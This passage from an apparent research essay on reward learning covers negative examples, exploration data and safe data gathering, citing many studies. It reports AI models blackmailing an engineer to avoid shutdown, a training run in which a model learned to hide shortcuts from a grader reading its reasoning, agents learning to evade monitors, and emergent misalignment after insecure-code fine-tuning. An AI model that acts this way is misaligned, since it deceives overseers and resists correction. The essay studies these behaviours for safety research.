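Much of this follows from how the update redistributes probability. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and A is wrong. A training step that penalizes A might change them to about 41, 36 and 23 percent. The other answers gain the probability that A loses, and the answers that were already more likely gain more of it. If B is correct, the model improves without any training signal that B is correct. If the correct answer starts with almost no probability, penalizing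 A mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues accordingly describe the method as refining the model's existing knowledge.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) get a similar benefit from supervised learning in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its responses are a mixture of correct ones, with distribution $\pi^+$, and incorrect ones, with distribution $\pi^-$:

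$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^-$$

Solving for $\pi^-$ expresses the distribution of wrong answers in terms of $\pi^+$, so fitting the wrong answers also trains the model of correct ones. Take a question with $p = 0.4$ and a wrong response that the old model gives 6 percent of the time. Its probability among the wrong answers is then $(0.06 - 0.4\,\pi^+)/0.6$, which is highest when $\pi^+$ is zero. With models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, training this way did clearly better than fine-tuning on correct responses alone and matched or beat leading reinforcement learning methods.

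In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect ones, then chose the answer whose probability under the first copy was highest relative to its probability under the second. During a critical phase of training, each negative example improved accuracy far more than a positive example did in ordinary fine-tuning. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than implausible ones, as with Winston's arches. Training on correct answers alone made the right answer more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones.

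All three experiments had an answer key. In mathematics, there is no need to measure how bad a wrong answer is. That would matter a great deal for medical advice, where the label "incorrect" would not distinguish a harmless slip from a fatal dose.

### Negative examples without the label

The same record can raise or lower a response's probability, depending on whether the model is trained to copy the response or penalized for it. If a negative example loses its label, it becomes a demonstration, and training on it makes the unwanted response more likely.

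In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did.

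A control experiment helps explain why. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant wrote the same code but the broader misbehavior did not appear, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. Plausibly, secretly harming a user is evidence about what kind of assistant is writing, and the model generalized from that.

Reward learning can still use examples of bad behavior. Pairs of secure and insecure code, with the insecure version marked as worse, don't train a reward model to favor insecure code. But the results of Betley, Tan and colleagues are a reason to keep the labels attached, especially when one team collects failures and another reuses them for fine-tuning.

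Labels can also go into the training text itself. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) marked passages as good or bad during training, then used the "good" mark to prompt the model afterward. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. The model still learned what bad text looks like, but it learned to produce it only after the "bad" mark.

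### What the evaluator doesn't see

Someone has to recognize bad behavior before labeling it. If a penalty follows only detected violations, a learner can avoid it by behaving well or by escaping detection. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes this choice for AI agents that earn rewards for completing tasks. In a simple version, breaking a rule earns an extra reward $g$, a monitor notices with probability $q$, and the penalty is $c$. Training to maximize reward then favors breaking the rule whenever

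$$g > q\,c$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, an agent benefits on average from breaking the rule if the monitor catches fewer than 10 percent of violations. If the monitor catches 20 percent at first, a violation loses 1 point on average. If the agent then learns to evade the monitor until it catches only 5 percent, a violation gains half a point on average. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. Baum argues that better monitors help but turn the problem into a contest that developers may not be able to risk losing even once.

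Google observed something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

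If the number of shortcuts really rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions. The negative examples mainly taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts.

Grading a model's written reasoning doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training runs, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines that conclusion, and mentions that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of several models to grading in 8 percent of training episodes. The effect probably depends on how much pressure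 the grading puts on the reasoning and how often the model has something to hide.

If an employer deducts points for muddy shoes, a courier may cross the lawn and then wipe their shoes, and those deliveries enter the data as good ones.

### From cases to reasons

Even with perfect labels, a learner has to generalize from the labeled cases to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how far this generalization extends. Earlier research had found that AI models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct was on ordinary chats in which the model had no tools and took no actions. Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to this gap in coverage.

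The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that rejected the unethical option. These good examples show a contrast that ordinary chats lack, because the AI could have acted badly in each scenario. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

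| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, unethical option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
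| The same advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ten thousand examples of declining a temptation almost the same as the one used in testing, which removed only about a third of the misbehavior. Training on responses that also explained why the model declined reduced misbehavior far more. To get these responses, they gave the model extra instructions about ethics and openness while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training.

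The advice data look nothing like the tests. A user describes a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the model discusses what to do without facing the temptation or acting itself. This dataset still worked as well on the tests as one 28 times its size that imitated them. It also gave the best results on a broader audit of misbehavior, where the scenarios that imitated the tests had not helped. Training on cases close to a test can therefore reduce misbehavior on that test without fixing the wider problem, which makes the problem harder to notice.

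Reasons may generalize better than individual cases because they identify the feature that matters. "Don't blackmail Kyle" covers one act, while "don't use private information to coerce someone" applies to many acts that no dataset contains. In the courier example, this is the difference between labeling the tracks as bad and explaining that they are bad because of collisions.

However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Leaving out that step raised misbehavior from about 1 to 19 percent, even though the unrevised responses also gave advice and reasons. The quality of the reasoning evidently matters, but the rewrite may also have improved other things. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand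 why several of their methods work.

More varied training data had a separate benefit. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing training chats made misbehavior on the tests fall faster during training, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the model had no need for the tools. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well together lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail.

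These results measure behavior, and a model can decline to blackmail anyone without having an accurate estimate of how bad blackmail is. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful actions in situations that their tests don't include. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training environments that encourage it.

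## How can exploratory data be gathered without doing harm?

The courier's employer would learn more from one crossing of the tracks than from another thousand deliveries along the path, but no employer can ask for it. The same difficulty affects exploratory data in general (records of behavior that someone chose at least partly for what it reveals), because the most informative acts are often ones that nobody should perform.

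One can learn about an act without performing it. The employer is missing several facts about the tracks, and each has its own source.

| What is unknown | Question at the crossing | Answer without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Where an action leads | Does a train come? | A timetable, a map or a simulator |
| How people judge the result | How much worse is that than mud? | Someone's verdict on a sketch |
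| What an expert would do next | Run on or turn back? | The courier's advice for that situation |

### Asking about behavior that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method built around invented episodes. ReQueST first trains a model of the environment on recorded behavior to predict what each action leads to. It uses this model to compose short episodes, and a person labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, a planner uses the environment model and these networks to choose actions in the real environment.

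Most randomly invented episodes would be dull, so ReQueST searches for the episode $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the episode's probability under the environment model and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. There are four versions of $J$. The table shows what each produced in a simple car racing game.

| The search looks for | Purpose | Example |
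|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Catch behavior that the reward model overrates | Driving down the road and turning |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behavior | Leaving the road as fast as possible |
| Disagreement among the networks | Settle unclear cases | Slowing down at the road's edge |
| Distance from earlier episodes | Add variety | Standing still |

A navigation task shows why this can work better than learning from real behavior. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner of a square, near the goal and far from a trap in the upper right. For the test, Reddy and colleagues moved the start to the upper right. Two comparison methods used feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST could get feedback on any point in the square. Its reward model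 identified every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap.

The search for high predicted reward also exposed a mistake before it could affect an agent's behavior. The initial demonstrations led up and to the right toward the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would earn even more reward. ReQueST therefore generated queries about the far corner, and the labels corrected the error.

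ReQueST outperformed learning from real behavior only when the agent started somewhere other than where it had trained. When the starting point was the same, ReQueST did no better and sometimes did worse. Someone who only wants good behavior in the old setting may not need hypothetical questions.

How realistic the questions should be depends on the task. In the navigation task, $\lambda$ had to be low because no realistic single step from the training start reaches the trap. The label depended only on where the agent ended up, so an impossible jump still got a correct label. In the racing game, strict realism worked best because freely invented images were hard to interpret.

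The experiments have two important limits. First, they used simulated people, programs that knew the true reward and so never misread a question. Second, the labels showed which states were unsafe but not how unsafe they were. Reddy and colleagues set the reward values by hand, with +1 for good states and −10 for unsafe ones in the navigation task, and +10 and −1 in the racing game.

### A test with real people

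In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the test with human contractors. An agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, seeing only a small image from its own viewpoint. In one version the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena, with instructions to explore widely while avoiding danger. Their 15,000 episodes trained the model of the environment. Contractors then spent 10 hours judging 700 short clips that the model had generated, drawing a curve between −1 and 1 for each clip to show how good each moment was. Collecting data on where actions lead therefore took 94 percent of the human time.

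The resulting agent collected two apples on average, and an agent acting at random collected one. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward collected all three, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Across versions of the arena, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. The standard agent's reward included a penalty of 1 for falling. When Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10, the agent failed to learn the task.

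They also removed every episode with a fall, collected new human judgments, and retrained everything. The agent was about as safe as before. People had drawn negative curves for clips that came near the edge, and this was enough to keep it away. The data didn't need to include falls because the approach to the edge was visible and gradual.

Many disasters have no gradual lead-up. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state turns into an unsafe one almost instantly. They suggest practicing with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes. A robot that has learned to keep its gripper closed while carrying might also do well enough without understanding what happens when it drops something. A habit like this would not have worked in another version of their arena, where blocks that the agent must not touch stood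 on the way to the apples.

The choice of clips mattered too. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips, which came from random actions, showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers replaced the curves with simple labels for eating an apple or being near danger, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The curves rewarded getting closer to an apple, so even clips in which the agent ate nothing were informative.

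### What people can judge from a simulation

A person who watches a simulated episode judges what the simulator predicts. Suppose the employer's simulator was trained on the courier's log, which contains no trains. It might show a courier stepping over the rails and arriving early, and the dispatcher would approve. That judgment would be sound given what the dispatcher saw, but the reward model would learn that crossing the rails is good.

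Rahtz and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. If the forbidden blocks were out of view in the first image, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers chose starting positions that kept the blocks in view. They concluded that their simulators did not stay coherent long enough, or match the real arena closely enough, to show that an agent was safe before release. A simulator can therefore produce useful questions without being accurate enough to confirm the result.

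One remedy is to ask about outcomes separately from actions. A dispatcher can reliably answer "Is it acceptable for a courier to be hit by a train?" whether or not the simulator includes trains. To answer "Is it acceptable to step over these rails?", the dispatcher has to predict what happens next. The more a timetable or an engineer can help with that prediction, the less the answer depends on the dispatcher's imagination.

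Outcomes can be hard to judge as well. Reddy and colleagues say a user may be unable to evaluate what an agent does with public transit systems or long courses of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues worry that future AI systems could interfere with their own rewards in ways people don't recognize. For such cases, both papers point to methods in which AI systems help people evaluate outcomes.

People may also respond differently to a sketch than they would to the real situation. Reddy and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it toward one. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to cause one would agree about every ordinary junction, so only the dilemma distinguishes them. This makes the question efficient, but almost nobody has faced the choice, and neither experiment tested whether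 answers to such questions match what people would want in the real situation.

### Expert advice in the learner's own situations

Asking how good a situation is doesn't reveal how to get out of it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collect that information with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner starts by copying an expert's demonstrations. It then acts for itself, and the expert states what they would do in every situation it reaches. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data, retrains and repeats the process.

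An ordinary imitator that errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can lose up to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, as the discussion of multi-agent imitation explained. DAgger measures the error rate in the learner's own situations instead, and the loss is then at most about

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 percent and a cost of at most 1 per step, the ordinary bound is 100. If an expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, DAgger's bound is 2. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ is 100 and the advantage disappears.

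DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are reversible, which is also when letting the learner make them does the least harm. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to take some of the actions during data collection, but report that leaving the learner in full control after the first round often works best. They tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one. To use it for driving on real roads, someone would have to present the learner's situations in a simulator or put an instructor at a second set of controls.

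Labeling also takes up the expert's time. The expert must label all $T$ steps of each episode, and one of the guarantees needs a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$. For 100 steps, that is about a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis could reduce the number of rounds to the order of $T$, which would bring the total to about 10,000 labels.

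These labels give reward learning limited information. If the courier is asked what to do when standing on the tracks, the answer "step off" shows that staying is worse than leaving, but not how much the courier would give up to avoid ending up there.

### Exploring in order to infer a reward

As with demonstrations, a learner can't infer a reward from expert advice without knowing where the actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) presents AceIRL, an algorithm that gathers this knowledge by exploring an unknown environment and receives the expert's advice as it explores.

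AceIRL's uncertainty about an action's reward is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits to that action. A simple version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that maximizes the total. The full version estimates how much each exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal.

Lindner and colleagues compared the two versions with random exploration and with TRAVEL, an earlier method that can request a sample from any situation without having to reach it first. The table shows how many samples each method needed to find a policy whose loss was less than 40 percent of the gap between the best and worst policies.

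| Environment | TRAVEL | Random exploration | Simple AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Planned exploration helped most where random behavior rarely gets far, and it made no difference in the small grid. In the first two environments, asking about any situation directly needed one-seventh to one-tenth as much data as exploring with full AceIRL. This is another argument for hypothetical questions, provided an accurate simulator exists.

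Zhao and colleagues also extend their pessimistic method for fixed datasets, described earlier, to a version that explores, called Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE). They object that Lindner and colleagues' measure of success largely ignores errors in the estimated dynamics, so a learner can score perfectly even when its set of rewards is far from the true one. RLE has the stricter goal of estimating total reward accurately for every policy.

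RLE first explores without any reward in mind, until it has a policy that visits everything reachable often enough. It then collects a dataset with this policy and applies the pessimistic method. The exploratory policy covers every other policy with a ratio of about $A$, the number of actions, in the averaged form that the guarantee uses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is at most

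$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

for $S$ states and $H$ steps. The bound for a fixed dataset has the same form, with the coverage ratio of a single policy in place of $A$. Exploration thus turns the ratio, which may be infinite for expert data, into a known and modest number.

Zhao and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method still needs on the order of $H^3 S A \min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With 10 steps ($H$), 100 states ($S$), 3 actions ($A$) and an accuracy of 0.1 ($\epsilon$), that is 90 million episodes, leaving out constants. Their upper bound holds only for $\epsilon$ below about $10^{-24}$ in this example, so it shows how the number of episodes grows but can't be used to plan how many to collect in practice.

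Neither algorithm takes danger into account. At the courier's crossing, covering every policy with a ratio of 3 would require the equally split log, which includes 3,333 collisions. Full AceIRL eventually ignores routes that can't be optimal, but at the start it treats every policy as plausible, so it could send a courier over the tracks to test that route.

Both guarantees also assume that each episode starts afresh, but a courier who is hit by a train can't start again. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes learning in environments with irreversible "trap" states, especially when the learner's assumptions about the environment may be wrong. A guarantee for such environments can't rely on the learner trying everything and gradually making fewer mistakes. The learner needs some advance information about where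 the traps are.

### Play, and staying within what people do

People already have much of that information, so one option is to let them explore. To produce play data, a person steers a robot without a set task and tries whatever occurs to them, such as opening drawers, pushing blocks or pressing buttons. Each short stretch of play demonstrates how to get from its first state to its last, so nobody has to label it. Play covers many more situations than demonstrations of individual tasks.

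*Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch, 2020) describes a way to extend a small amount of human play automatically. Trained on 32 minutes of human play, a simulated robot succeeded in 65.6 percent of attempts at 18 tasks that were specified only at test time. The researchers then trained a second policy to imitate the human play and used it to generate 10 more hours of play. Training the robot on both raised its success rate to 74.6 percent. Replacing the imitated play with random movements made the robot perform worse than with human play alone, because random movements almost never grasp a block or open a door.

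The quality of the imitation was important. When the imitating network was smaller, the 10 extra hours lowered the success rate to 54.2 percent.

Play data mostly shows what actions lead to. It contains no judgments of the results, and people at play still avoid destructive actions such as smashing the table. Someone who learned from play what drawers and buttons do would still need to ask which results people want.

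*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) confines exploration to what demonstrators do. Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup without saying which one. The robot should offer one cup after another, rather than wave its arm at random or keep offering the same cup. Plain imitation is slow here because it repeats the most common choice. An imitator of the courier would take the lawn 5 percent of the time and so need 20 deliveries on average to try it once.

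Their policy receives its own recent history as an input, along with a setting for how much new ground to cover. To measure coverage, they count visits $N(s)$ to each state that demonstrators reach often enough. In the simplest case, the measure is

$$\text{coverage} = \left(\sum_{s} \frac{1}{N(s)+\lambda}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and only the street and the mud as destinations, two path deliveries give a coverage of 0.75, while one path and one lawn delivery give 1. A policy set to explore would therefore try the lawn on its second delivery. The tracks don't enter the sum because no demonstrator went there.

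This limits harm to the kinds already in the demonstrations, although it makes those harms more frequent. For the same reason, it can't reveal anything about the tracks, and it is a poor way to measure unfamiliar dangers. It works well for finding out which familiar behavior suits a new situation.

### Exploration with language models

When a language model writes a dangerous answer that only a trained annotator reads, the annotator can judge the model's actual behavior at little risk. The text doesn't have to be simulated, though predicting a user's reaction to it would require a simulator. The risk returns when the model can use tools, because a command to delete files will delete them even during data collection.

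Exploration bonuses are attractive when the risk is low. An optimistic learner adds a bonus where a pessimistic learner would subtract a penalty. In the earlier example with three responses, where nobody had judged C, the optimistic learner would produce C to have it judged. The method that Chen, Chen and colleagues used in 2025 to remove the exponential factor for comparisons explores this way, by favoring responses that people might prefer to the current comparison responses.

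Optimistic exploration quickly stops sampling bad options. Suppose an option's bonus after $n$ judgments is $5/\sqrt{n}$. The learner keeps trying an option that is 1 point worse than the best one for about 25 judgments, but drops an option that is 10 points worse after one. This is efficient for finding good responses, but it leaves the learner with the least information about the worst ones.

To learn about bad responses, developers have to elicit them deliberately. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million samples, an instruction or adversarial prompt that raises the rate to one in twenty reduces the samples needed for one example from about a million to about 20. However, a model told to be harmful may write cruder answers than the harmful ones it gives unprompted. A reward model trained on the cruder answers could miss the subtler ones, so annotators also need to see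 responses that the current reward model rates highly, as in ReQueST.

UK AISI describes a more ambitious goal, which is to use the information inside a model to construct situations in which it would behave badly. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "eliciting bad contexts". Developers could then collect judgments about those situations before users encounter them. Researchers don't yet know whether models contain enough information for this.

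Safety measures can reduce coverage. If a model may decline whenever it is unsure, it causes less harm, but its answers to the hardest questions will be missing from the training data. UK AISI therefore asks for methods that let a system decline risky cases while the people overseeing it still learn as much as possible. A simple method would be to withhold the draft answer from the user and send it to an annotator.

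### Is a small exploratory share enough?

Adding even a little exploratory data to expert data greatly lowers the coverage ratio. If a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from a source whose coverage ratio is at most $C$ for every policy, the ratio for the combined data is at most $C/\alpha$ for every policy. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 deliveries are split equally among the three routes and an expert takes the path on the rest. The tracks then have about 33 records, and their ratio falls from infinity to 300. If rewards were recorded, those records would be enough to estimate the value of the tracks to within about 3 points, and the path would still have nearly all its records.

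When a task takes several steps, exploring for whole episodes reaches rare outcomes far more often than exploring on scattered steps. Suppose a revealing outcome requires five particular actions in a row, none of which the expert would take, and each step offers three actions. If the learner acts at random on 1 percent of individual steps, the sequence occurs about 4 times in 10 trillion episodes. If it acts at random throughout 1 percent of episodes, the sequence occurs about once in 24,000 episodes. The data set aside for exploration should therefore consist of whole exploratory episodes, or of episodes that start in an unusual situation.

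The records must also show which actions were exploratory. Otherwise, the noisy-choice model would attribute the proportions of actions in the log to preference, as it did when the expert's and the trainee's deliveries were mixed. With 33 records each, the lawn and the tracks would both seem 5.7 points worse than the path at $\kappa = 1$.

It is more economical to explore only where the existing data leave gaps. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, determine the fewest new episodes that a learner needs on top of a fixed dataset with recorded rewards. They show that combining the two sources can beat either one alone. For a single choice, their condition requires the total number of records of each option to be at least about

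$$n(a) \ge \frac{\beta}{\max(\Delta_a^2,\ \epsilon^2)}$$

where $\Delta_a$ is how much worse the option is than the best one, $\epsilon$ is the loss that the learner may accept, and $\beta$ depends on the problem and the required confidence. If the courier's 500 lawn deliveries are just enough for a gap of 1 point, then five crossings are enough for a gap of 10.

Five collisions are far fewer than 3,333, but even five are unacceptable. The condition requires them because the learner has to prove that its policy is nearly the best. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano show that proving this takes more coverage than finding a good policy. A pessimistic learner takes the path with no crossings, but it can't prove that the tracks aren't better.

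The employer can instead settle that question with a timetable and the dispatcher's judgment. UK AISI lists a similar task among its open problems, which is to find lower and upper limits on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions, even if the exact reward stays unknown. At the crossing, the timetable shows that a train always comes, and the dispatcher says that being hit is worse than walking through mud, so the tracks are worth less than the lawn's −1. The log already shows that the path is worth at least −0.17, so the employer can rule out the tracks without anyone crossing them.
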